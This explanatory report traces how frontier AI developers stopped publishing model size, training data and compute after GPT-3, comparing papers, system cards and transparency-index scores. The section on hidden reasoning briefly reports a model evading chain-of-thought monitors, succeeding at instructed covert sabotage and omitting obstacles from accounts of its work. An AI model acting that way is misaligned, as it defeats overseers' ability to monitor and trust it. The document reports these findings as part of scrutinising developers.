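# Declining technical openness at frontier AI developers

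## What AI developers used to publish and what outsiders could learn from it

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Until about 2022, most of them publicly described the design, size and training data of their largest models and the amount of computation used to build them. This practice, called technical openness, declined after March 2023, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, left those facts out of its report on the model GPT-4. Most of its competitors have since done the same, although several Chinese companies still publish detailed papers and let anyone download their models.

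The decline in openness matters for science and competition, and it may also matter for international agreements on AI. Governments and campaigners have begun to discuss prohibiting some kinds of AI, and a prohibition does little good if nobody can tell when a company has broken it. In hindsight, developers' papers seem to have been one way to detect violations, though how useful they were depends on what they contained.

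### Building a large language model

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing a probability for each possible next word, given the words so far. Engineers choose its architecture, which is the plan of the calculation, but do not write grammar or facts into it by hand. The architecture contains a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A model's size is its number of parameters. Almost all large language models are transformers, a design in which text passes through a stack of layers. Each layer first combines information from different positions in the text (a step called attention) and then processes each position separately.

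A model's parameters start out random, so its output is gibberish until it is trained. The training data is a huge body of text, which software cuts into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used 16.2 billion words of web text, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. The model predicts each next token in a stretch of the training text. The training program then measures how wrong the predictions were, works backwards through the layers to find how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over billions of tokens. The training method covers the remaining choices, such as how large each adjustment is.

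Training a model to predict the next word also teaches it many other skills. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2, which was trained only on this objective and could do some rudimentary translation and summarisation.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The weights are the model's parameters at the end of training, stored as a file. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model or train it further without asking the developer, but the file contains no readable record of the training text.

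### Three things that people call openness

When a company calls a model "open", it may mean that it has published the technical details, released the weights, or reported how the model did on safety tests. A company can do one of these without the others. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of such systems, lists the architecture, parameter count and training tokens of Google's April 2022 model PaLM, but gives its licence as closed source. The public knew how Google had built PaLM but could not download it. A company can also release the weights without describing the training data, or publish a long system card, a report on a model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards, without stating the model's size.

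Technical openness refers only to publishing technical details, such as how much computation a company used and what text it trained on. Outsiders cannot learn these details from open weights or safety reports, although open weights help some researchers far more than any paper could, and safety reports cover matters that cannot be inferred from a parameter count.

### What the GPT-3 paper contained

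The paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020, shows how much a developer was willing to publish. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) gave the architecture of eight models of increasing size. The largest, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters in 96 layers. OpenAI trained all eight on 300 billion tokens, using Nvidia V100 chips in a cluster that Microsoft provided. An appendix listed the training settings in enough detail for another laboratory to copy them.

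The paper also broke down the training data. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, supplied 60% of the text the model was trained on, after filtering had cut it from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. Pages that Reddit users had linked to supplied 22%, two collections of books 8% each, and English Wikipedia 3%. The paper described the book collections, Books1 and Books2, only as "internet-based books corpora", so a reader cannot tell which books they held or where OpenAI got them. The paper also disclosed a mistake. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove passages from the training text that also appeared in their tests, but a bug left some of them in. Retraining would have cost too much, so they measured how the overlap affected the results and dropped several tests from the paper.

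This much detail lets a reader check the developer's figures against each other. The Reddit-linked collection held 19 billion tokens. If it made up 22% of the 300 billion training tokens, training went through it about 3.5 times, but the same table gives 2.9, so one of the numbers must be wrong. The error is harmless, but nobody could have found it if the paper had said only "a mixture of public and licensed data".

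### Working out the compute

The most useful thing an outsider could take from such a paper was the amount of computation, and the calculation is short. When a model reads a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so two operations. Working backwards to find the errors costs about twice as much, which adds four. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

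For GPT-3 this gives 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10²³ in their appendix because they used the more exact size of 174.6 billion parameters. A machine performing a million billion operations every second would need about ten years to do this.

The match shows that a reader could have calculated the total without OpenAI printing it, but it does not independently confirm the figure, since OpenAI applied the same rule to the same inputs. The reader would not even have needed the published parameter count. Kaplan and colleagues calculate the count for a standard transformer as 12 × the number of layers × the square of the width, where the width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives 173.9 billion parameters. The tables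 that represent the vocabulary and the positions in the text add about 0.6 billion, for a total of 174.6 billion parameters after rounding. A developer that wanted to misstate the size of its model would have had to misstate the architecture to match.

The rule of six ignores the part of the attention step that grows with the length of the text, which Brown and colleagues put at usually under 10% of the total for the models they compared. For GPT-3, the formula in Kaplan and colleagues makes it about 1.4%. A bigger complication is that some architectures do not use all their parameters on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small routing component sends each token to only a few of many sub-networks. The number to put into the rule is then the active parameters, meaning those used on a given token. Google's Switch Transformer of 2021 had about 1.7 trillion parameters in total, far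 more than GPT-3, but that total is a poor guide to how much compute its training took.

### The norm, and an early exception

In its founding post, OpenAI (2015) promised that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" in any form from papers to code, and that it would share any patents with the world. An early mission statement, written when OpenAI had 60 research and engineering staff, was more guarded. It said that OpenAI would not keep information private for private benefit, but expected to eventually create formal processes for keeping some things private.

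When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the full weights. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by later standards, but OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. It then released larger versions one at a time so that people could study the effects of each. A version with 345 million parameters followed in May, and OpenAI released the full model with its weights later that year. In the February post, OpenAI cited its Charter, where it had predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing, and said GPT-2 might be the beginning of this.

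Even so, the exception was mild compared with what came later. OpenAI withheld the weights for some months, but it disclosed the model's size from the first day and explained how it had gathered the training text. It also acknowledged that some other researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many did so and allow time for discussion.

Other developers published in the same way, and other researchers used the numbers they disclosed. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, March 2022), from Google's London sister company DeepMind, tabulated the largest models of the day. Most had been trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. Developers had been following Kaplan and colleagues, who recommended that a company with ten times the computing budget make its model 5.5 times larger and use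 only 1.8 times as much text.

The DeepMind team trained over 400 smaller models to test this, and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. It then trained a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of computation as its earlier model, Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on between one and two tokens per parameter.

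DeepMind's Chinchilla study contained valuable knowledge, and publishing it made that knowledge free to every competitor. It also let critics examine the work. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) attempts to replicate the study. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) compares it with the earlier OpenAI work and points out that Kaplan and colleagues left the vocabulary and position tables out of their parameter counts, while the DeepMind team included them. Outsiders can find such a difference only if both teams have disclosed what they counted.

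Google's PaLM followed in April 2022. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, reported that the model had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips, which ran at 57.8% of their theoretical maximum speed. They also reported that 22% of the training text was in languages other than English and 5% was computer code. The accompanying paper included a model card and a datasheet on the training data.

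Papers like these let anyone compare the training runs of rival companies. The model sizes and token counts in the table come from Hoffmann and colleagues, except PaLM's, which come from *Transformer models*. The last column applies the rule of six.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
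| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The results are approximate, and for Gopher the rule gives a figure about an eighth lower than DeepMind's own count of 5.76 × 10²³. That is close enough for most purposes. For example, PaLM took about eight times as much computation as GPT-3, and no plausible error in the rule would change the order of magnitude.

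### Red lines and the self-revealing breach

A red line is an absolute prohibition on an AI behaviour, use or kind of development. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, distinguishes what people may do with a system from what the system itself may do. A ban on mass surveillance of public spaces restricts people, while a requirement that a system refuse to help anyone with biological weapons restricts the system. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* suggests other limits on systems, including bans on copying themselves without authorisation and breaking into computer systems. An agreement could also restrict development directly, for instance by forbidding any training run above a set amount of compute. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, among them Nobel laureates and former heads of state, called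 on governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026.

Both texts call for developers to prove, before release, that their systems will stay within the set limits. This is a sensible demand of a company that intends to comply, but one that has decided to break the rule will not volunteer the proof, so someone else has to discover the violation.

Sometimes violators reveal their own violations. When Chinese researchers first edited the genes of a human embryo in 2015, other scientists pleaded with the field not to make a baby that way, at least for now. On 25 November 2018, MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018) reported that a team seemed to be doing so, citing medical documents posted online in China that month. The scientist was He Jiankui of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, who had entered the trial in a Chinese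 registry. According to *Making sense of it all*, He Jiankui announced on YouTube the same day that gene-edited twin girls had been born, then told a summit in Hong Kong that a second woman was pregnant with an edited embryo.

This is a self-revealing breach, a violation that becomes known without an inspection because the violator announces or publishes it. The data that He Jiankui presented let other geneticists critique the experiment in detail, as Wang and Yang (2019) did in *Gene-edited babies*. But the announcement came too late to prevent anything, since the twins were already alive, and it was incomplete. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* notes that crucial details of the procedures, the company ties and the institutional support remain unclear.

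Disclosure also depended on having something to boast about. He Jiankui had a scientific first to claim, and he could get credit for it only if people heard about it. Researchers have less reason to announce bad news. In July 2026, *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) reported that a leading Chinese medical university was investigating the death of a child in an experimental trial. CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing* reports the finding that the girl had died the year before, after treatment for a condition that did not threaten her life. A death in a trial is not the same as crossing a red line, but the case suggests that researchers' willingness to announce something depends a lot on what it is.

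In 2020, a developer's own publications could reveal a breach of one kind of red line, a cap on training compute. Had an agreement set the cap at 10²³ FLOP, the appendix to the GPT-3 paper would have shown that OpenAI used about three times that much. But OpenAI chose to publish the paper and include the numbers, and with no such agreement in force, it had no violation to hide.

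## What was withheld from GPT-4 onward

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which is about 100 pages long. Roughly one paragraph explains how the company built the model, and the description would also have fitted most of GPT-4's competitors. According to the report, GPT-4 is a transformer trained to predict the next token, using public data, such as web pages, and data licensed from other companies. OpenAI then adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely.

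OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for giving "no further details" about GPT-4's architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method, "or similar". Less than three years earlier, Brown and colleagues had covered every item on that list for GPT-3, though they were vague about the books in the training data. "Or similar" presumably also covers the length of the training run. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 gives the month when training finished, August 2022, but not when it began.

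### What the GPT-4 report did disclose

Most of the report describes what GPT-4 could do. It scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, around the 90th percentile of human candidates, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the 10th. On MMLU, an exam-style test, it scored 86.4%, compared with Chinchilla's 67.6%. OpenAI also included poor results. GPT-4's rating in Codeforces programming contests was 392, higher than GPT-3.5's 260 but still below the 5th percentile.

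The report also has a technical result that would have interested any competitor. OpenAI had predicted how well GPT-4 would perform before it finished training, using much smaller models. The measure was loss, which is how badly a model predicts text, and OpenAI fitted this curve to the small models:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

C is training compute and L is the loss. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and a and b come from the fit, with b negative so that loss falls as compute rises. The small models each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, yet the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. OpenAI made a similar forecast for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, leaving out the 15 hardest and using models with at most a thousandth of the compute. That forecast also worked well, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of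 problems.

OpenAI published all this without revealing how much compute GPT-4 took, because its graphs measure compute as a fraction of GPT-4's. If a model's compute is C and GPT-4's is G, the graphs use x = C/G, which puts GPT-4 at x = 1. The curve L = aCᵇ + c then becomes L = (aGᵇ)xᵇ + c, which has the same shape with a different constant in front. A reader can see that the forecast was good but cannot recover G. If OpenAI had stated the compute of even one of the small models, anyone could have read its ratio to GPT-4 off the graph and calculated G. Outsiders could not repeat the loss measurement either, because the test text was OpenAI's internal code.

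OpenAI disclosed a few facts about GPT-4's training data in the report because they affected test scores. It found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, had accidentally been mixed into the training text, and dropped BIG-bench from the results. It had also deliberately included some of the practice problems from GSM-8K, a test of school mathematics. OpenAI had been similarly candid about overlapping test passages in the GPT-3 paper, but that paper also included a table of the whole dataset, which the GPT-4 report did not.

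### The missing items in later reports

Google followed within two months. It had published the size, data and hardware of PaLM in April 2022, but it withheld the size and architectural details of PaLM 2 in May 2023. Google did disclose that the largest PaLM 2 model was significantly smaller than the largest PaLM and used more training compute. By the rule of six, a smaller model that used more compute must have trained on more text. So if PaLM 2 had a standard design, its largest model had fewer than PaLM's 540 billion parameters and trained on more than PaLM's 780 billion tokens.

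The first Gemini report, in December 2023, gave parameter counts only for two small models meant for phones (1.8 billion and 3.25 billion). Google's *Gemini 2.5* report (2025) described the models as sparse mixture-of-experts transformers but gave neither the total nor the active number of parameters.

Anthropic had no earlier practice of openness about its Claude models to abandon. Its card for Claude 3, published in March 2024, gave no parameter count and described the training data by type: public web pages, non-public data from third parties, material from paid workers, and text that Anthropic had generated itself. More than two years later, Anthropic described the training data for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in much the same way, as "a proprietary mix" of public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. A reader can learn almost nothing specific to any one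 model from descriptions this general. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of both models as undisclosed. Anthropic did disclose that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, so outsiders know that both came from the same training run.

Developers have continued to disclose some details about their hardware. Google reported that it trained Gemini 2.5 on several pods of 8,960 TPUv5p chips each, spread over more than one data centre. To calculate the training compute, a reader would also need to know how many pods were used, how long they ran and how efficiently. Narang and Chowdhery had given both the chip count and the efficiency for PaLM.

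Outsiders have probably fallen furthest behind on training methods, because there is now more to describe. GPT-3 was trained in one stage, and an appendix listed the settings. Developers now follow that stage with long rounds of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. In their cards, they tend to mention this stage in a sentence or two, without saying which problems the model practised on or how much of the compute went into it.

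Developers never routinely disclosed how long training took. Brown and colleagues reported how much computation GPT-3 took but not how many days, so readers could estimate the duration only by guessing how many chips OpenAI used.

### Meta from Llama 3 to Muse

Meta was the main American exception in 2024. That July it released the weights of Llama 3 405B with a paper of more than 90 pages. The model has 405 billion parameters in 126 layers and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives the same total. Meta used up to about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips and recorded 466 interruptions to training in one 54-day period. The model card lists 30.84 million chip-hours of training, which would take about 78 days on 16,384 chips.

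Even Meta's Llama 3 paper did not name the sources of its training data. It gave the mix only by subject: about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. The GPT-3 paper had included a table of sources, which showed, for example, that 3% of the training text was Wikipedia.

Meta again released weights for Llama 4 in April 2025, but published the main figures in a blog post and a model card instead of a long paper. It announced Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 without releasing weights, and offered the model through its own app and a private preview for selected partners. systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)* warns against calling it an open-weight successor to Llama 4, since its licence, distribution and level of technical disclosure differ.

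Meta published a safety document with the new model, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, and sets out the evidence behind the decision to launch. In announcing these reports, Meta promised to include the places "where our evaluations fell short". The Llama 3 paper also had a safety section, including tests of whether the model helped people plan chemical, biological or cyber attacks, so Meta had already shown that a developer could publish technical and safety information together.

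Meta continued to release the weights of some models. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on local machines. NVIDIA (2026) lists it as a dense transformer with 29.6 billion parameters, all of which are used for every token. A larger release, Muse Spark Open, is a mixture-of-experts model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, according to LLM Reference's *Muse Models by AI at Meta*. The same overview lists no size for Muse Wonder, Meta's flagship, which customers can reach only through Meta's servers. A company can keep a model's parameter count secret only if it also keeps the weights, because anyone who has the file can count the parameters.

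### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is a good test of how much a reader can now learn, because OpenAI described it in three places. The longest description is the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), whose section on data and training has three short paragraphs. The first is a single sentence stating that OpenAI used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. The second explains in general terms that reinforcement learning teaches the company's models to reason before they answer. The third is about how to compare test scores with those of older models. The section does not give the model's size, architecture, compute or quantity of data.

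OpenAI used to disclose more than this, even after GPT-4. The equivalent sentence in its GPT-5.2 card, *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), at least named the kinds of source: the public internet, partner companies, and users and human trainers.

A longer version of the missing list appears in a document that European Union law requires from companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a seven-page form. For text, OpenAI ticked the highest of three boxes, more than 10 trillion tokens. Llama 3 would have fallen in the same range in 2024, as would a model trained on ten times as much text. The middle box, 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, covers both GPT-3 and models trained on thirty times more text.

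OpenAI gave more information elsewhere in the form. It named Common Crawl as a source and its own models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as writers of synthetic training data. It said it also used other internal and third-party models for this, but did not name them. It paid experienced professionals to produce examples of office work. It collected some of the data as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before release, so at least part of the training must have happened in August. OpenAI avoided other questions. Asked for the most relevant domain names its crawler had visited, it listed categories such as "legal and government resources" instead of domains. Asked whether it had commercial licences from rightsholders, it ticked "Other" instead of yes or no. It dated its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed, but did not explain where the early material came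 from.

The third source is the press. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that Astra was its largest training run ever, using more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, at a site in Texas. This is the closest OpenAI came to giving a compute figure, but it omits the type of chip and how long the run lasted. Without those details, the statement could describe training runs that differ several-fold in compute.

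OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again has a section on data and training. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards at length, set out to skip whatever looked as expected, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) has no heading for this section. The European form for GPT-6 Astra covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", which may or may not include GPT-6.2. The two models may share much of their training. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* gives the newer model's knowledge cutoff as 18 May 2026, and OpenAI's crawl for GPT-6 Astra also ended in May. This is weak evidence, because a company could train two separate models on the same text.

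Google has moved slightly the other way. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) promises "more essential information" than earlier Gemini cards. It names the type of architecture, the kinds of data and the use of Google's own chips, but not the model's size. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a running list, shows that the company has kept publishing a card for each release, including one for Gemini 4 Argon, which it updated on 13 October 2026.

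The table shows what developers disclosed about six models in their papers and cards. The Astra column also draws on the European form and Axios, and the chip-hours for Llama 3 come from Meta's model card.

| Item | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | Llama 3 405B (2024) | Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | Claude Fable 5 (2026) | GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Full description | "Transformer-style" | Full description | Mixture-of-experts transformer | Withheld | Withheld |
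| Parameters | 175 billion | Withheld | 405 billion | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Training data | 300 billion tokens, with the share of each source | Public and licensed data | 15.6 trillion tokens, with shares by subject | Kinds of data | Kinds of source | Over 10 trillion tokens, kinds of source |
| Training compute | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | Withheld | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
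| Hardware | Nvidia V100 chips | Withheld | Up to about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips | Google TPU chips | Withheld | Over 100,000 GPUs |
| Training method | Detailed settings | RLHF, no details | Detailed settings and later stages | Reinforcement learning, few details | Mostly withheld | Reinforcement learning, few details |
| Training duration | Not given | End date only | 30.84 million chip-hours | Withheld | Withheld | Some data from August 2026 |

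### Hidden reasoning text

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, its first model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. This chain of thought can run to many pages as the model tries an approach, finds a mistake and starts again. OpenAI hid it from users, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Users saw a model-written summary instead, but paid for the hidden tokens as if they were visible.

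Some other companies initially showed their models' raw reasoning, but Anthropic and Google later replaced much of it with summaries. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed the full reasoning of its R1 model in January 2025, and Anthropic did the same with Claude 3.7 Sonnet that February. With the Claude 4 models in May, Anthropic began summarising all but the shorter chains of reasoning. Google replaced the raw reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro with summaries in the same month, and some software developers complained that they could no longer see why their programs went wrong.

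Reasoning text matters to technical openness even though, unlike a parameter count, it is model output and not a fact about how the company built the model. A rival can train its own model on the text, which is a form of distillation, and a researcher can learn from it what kind of problem-solving the training encouraged. The text is also evidence about behaviour, since a model's plan to cheat on a task sometimes appears in it.

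OpenAI itself relies on this evidence and runs automatic monitors over its models' reasoning. It reported in the GPT-6 Astra card that the monitors were becoming less reliable. Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to carry out certain acts of sabotage without being caught, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI later added some examples of the reasoning to the card, but the company chose them, and users who want to know whether Astra reasons that way on ordinary tasks have only the summaries.

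### More pages about behaviour and risk

While the technical sections shrank, the rest of the documents grew much longer. Brown and colleagues had included a section on GPT-3's wider effects, covering misuse, energy use and biases about gender, race and religion. They did not test whether the model could help somebody make a weapon or break into a computer, and such tests would have found little. For GPT-4, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts try to get dangerous behaviour out of the model, and published a system card on the results.

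Recent system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI are long but give little space to training data. Anthropic's card for Claude 3 was about 40 pages long. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* puts the card for those two models at 319 pages. The card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, covers cybersecurity skills, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and the model's welfare, but its section on training data starts on page 11 and the next section starts on page 12. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card is 28,000 words long, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, which compares 28 cards from nine companies. The printable version has about a page on data and training, and 28 pages on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning.

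OpenAI disclosed information about GPT-6.2 Astra that a parameter count would not have revealed and that a company might have preferred to keep quiet. It reported that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework, which means that with the right tools the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also reported that the model was more likely than its predecessor to omit known obstacles when describing its work. Astra was OpenAI's first public release to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement, the company's category for models that can speed up AI research.

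The weakness of system cards is that the developer mostly chooses, runs and marks the tests. Outside bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the firm Apollo Research, contributed some of the Astra results, but most came from OpenAI. Readers of the GPT-3 paper could at least check its numbers against each other. To check a system card, they usually have to test the model themselves, which they cannot do for results that depend on hidden reasoning or on versions without safeguards. Within three weeks of publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected scores from a health test it had misconfigured and added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable. To its credit, OpenAI logged these changes publicly. An outsider would have struggled to find the health error.

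### Late and missing cards

System cards are useful for judging a release only if they come out in time, and in 2025 several did not. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model on 25 March 2025 and published nothing about its safety that day. Google's short *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared 22 days later, on 16 April. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was "made generally available". The full report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, twelve weeks after the public release.

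OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 that July and described it as the most intelligent model in the world, but did not publish a card until August. Each company could decide for itself whether a release was experimental, not at the frontier, or not urgent to document.

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Google and other companies had made these commitments in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul co-hosted by the British government. The signatories argued that Google had released a powerful model without the information it had promised to provide.

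The parliamentarians had a fair complaint about the delay, though the commitments are loosely worded. Companies promised "public transparency" about how they assess and manage severe risks, but set no deadline for publishing a report on each model. They also allowed themselves to withhold commercially sensitive information if the harm of disclosing it would outweigh the benefit to society. The commitments do not require companies to publish a model's size, training data or compute. If Google had released its full report on the first day, that would have largely resolved the complaint, but the report does not say how many parameters Gemini 2.5 Pro has.

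## How far disclosure has fallen

A few reports from a few companies may not show whether developers in general disclose less than before. The closest thing to a yearly survey that asks many companies the same questions is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times. (A foundation model, such as GPT-4 or Llama 3, is a large model that people can adapt to many purposes.) The average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.69 in December 2025.

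*Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Stanford HAI's latest announcement, is broadly right, but the Index's average scores are a poor guide to the size of the decline. They also start too late to show how far disclosure has fallen since GPT-3 and PaLM. The Index's first edition came out seven months after the GPT-4 report, when OpenAI and Google had already stopped publishing the size of their largest models.

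The December 2025 edition still seems to be the newest. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, a November 2026 paper, uses it to describe the current state of disclosure.

### How the Index works

The Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 are "upstream", meaning they concern what goes into a model, such as data, compute and training methods. One of these is whether the developer discloses how much compute it used in the final training run. Another 30 indicators concern the model itself, including its size, its test results and how the company released it. The remaining 36 concern what happens after release, such as usage policies and incident reports. The researchers score each company on a single flagship model.

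For the 2023 *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the research team searched for whatever companies had made public. For version 1.1 (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), the team instead asked each company to fill in a report covering all 100 indicators, and companies could include facts they had never published. The team then published the reports.

For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) again asked companies for reports, but only 7 of the 23 they contacted agreed. That is 30%, down from 74% the year before, according to the project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. The team compiled reports on six more companies from public documents, which an AI agent helped them find. Two researchers scored every answer separately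 and agreed on 89.4% of them. Each company then saw its scores and could contest them or disclose more, which raised the average score by 9.71 points.

A company can sometimes earn a point without supplying the information, for example by stating that its cloud provider holds the energy figures and naming that provider. It can also decline to answer. Amazon acknowledged that it does not publicly disclose the information covered by 33 of the indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30.

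Yes-or-no scoring does not check whether an answer makes sense. In 2024 the AI company Writer earned about half its points with new information, including that it had trained its models on 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips for 74 days. That comes to about 1.8 million chip-hours, twice the 910,000 that Writer gave in the same answer. Bommasani and colleagues admit to other weaknesses. They usually rounded up when an answer deserved half a point, and companies could choose to submit their best-documented model.

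### Who scores well

The table gives the scores of all 13 companies in the 2025 edition, with earlier scores where they exist. The last two columns show how many indicators each company satisfied in 2025, out of five on the properties of the training data (such as its size and mix of languages) and nine on compute.

| Company | Model scored in 2025 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Data properties (of 5) | Compute (of 9) |
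|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | – | 64 | 95 | 5 | 9 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | – | 56 | 72 | 2 | 9 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 25 | 75 | 66 | 0 | 2 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 36 | 51 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 40 | 47 | 41 | 0 | 1 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 12 | 41 | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 48 | 49 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | – | – | 32 | 1 | 4 |
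| Meta | Llama 4 | 54 | 60 | 31 | 1 | 2 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | – | – | 26 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | – | 55 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | – | – | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | – | – | 14 | 0 | 1 |

None of the top three is a frontier developer. IBM told the Index that its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost about $10 million in total, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. Writer said its model cost $7–8 million. All three companies sell mainly to businesses, and Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask more questions about training data and risks than consumers do.

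The total score is also a weak measure of technical openness, because most of the indicators concern other things. Anthropic has the highest score of any frontier developer, but it earned only 3 of the 34 upstream points. Its other 43 points came from subjects such as risk testing, privacy and usage policies. OpenAI and xAI also earned 3 upstream points or fewer. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic model information, which covers size and architecture.

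### Data and compute

Companies scored worst on training data. On average, they satisfied 15% of the indicators on the properties of their data, and eight of the 13 satisfied none. Only Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer disclosed how much data they had used. Companies did better on data acquisition, averaging 31%, but only IBM named the sources of its licensed data. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Brown and colleagues had examined this overlap at length for GPT-3.

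The average for compute was 26%, but most companies scored lower, because IBM and Writer raised the average by satisfying all nine indicators. They were the only two to disclose the compute used in the final training run. The easiest indicator was the name of the compute provider, which nine companies disclosed. A company with its own data centres could satisfy it by saying that it used its own chips.

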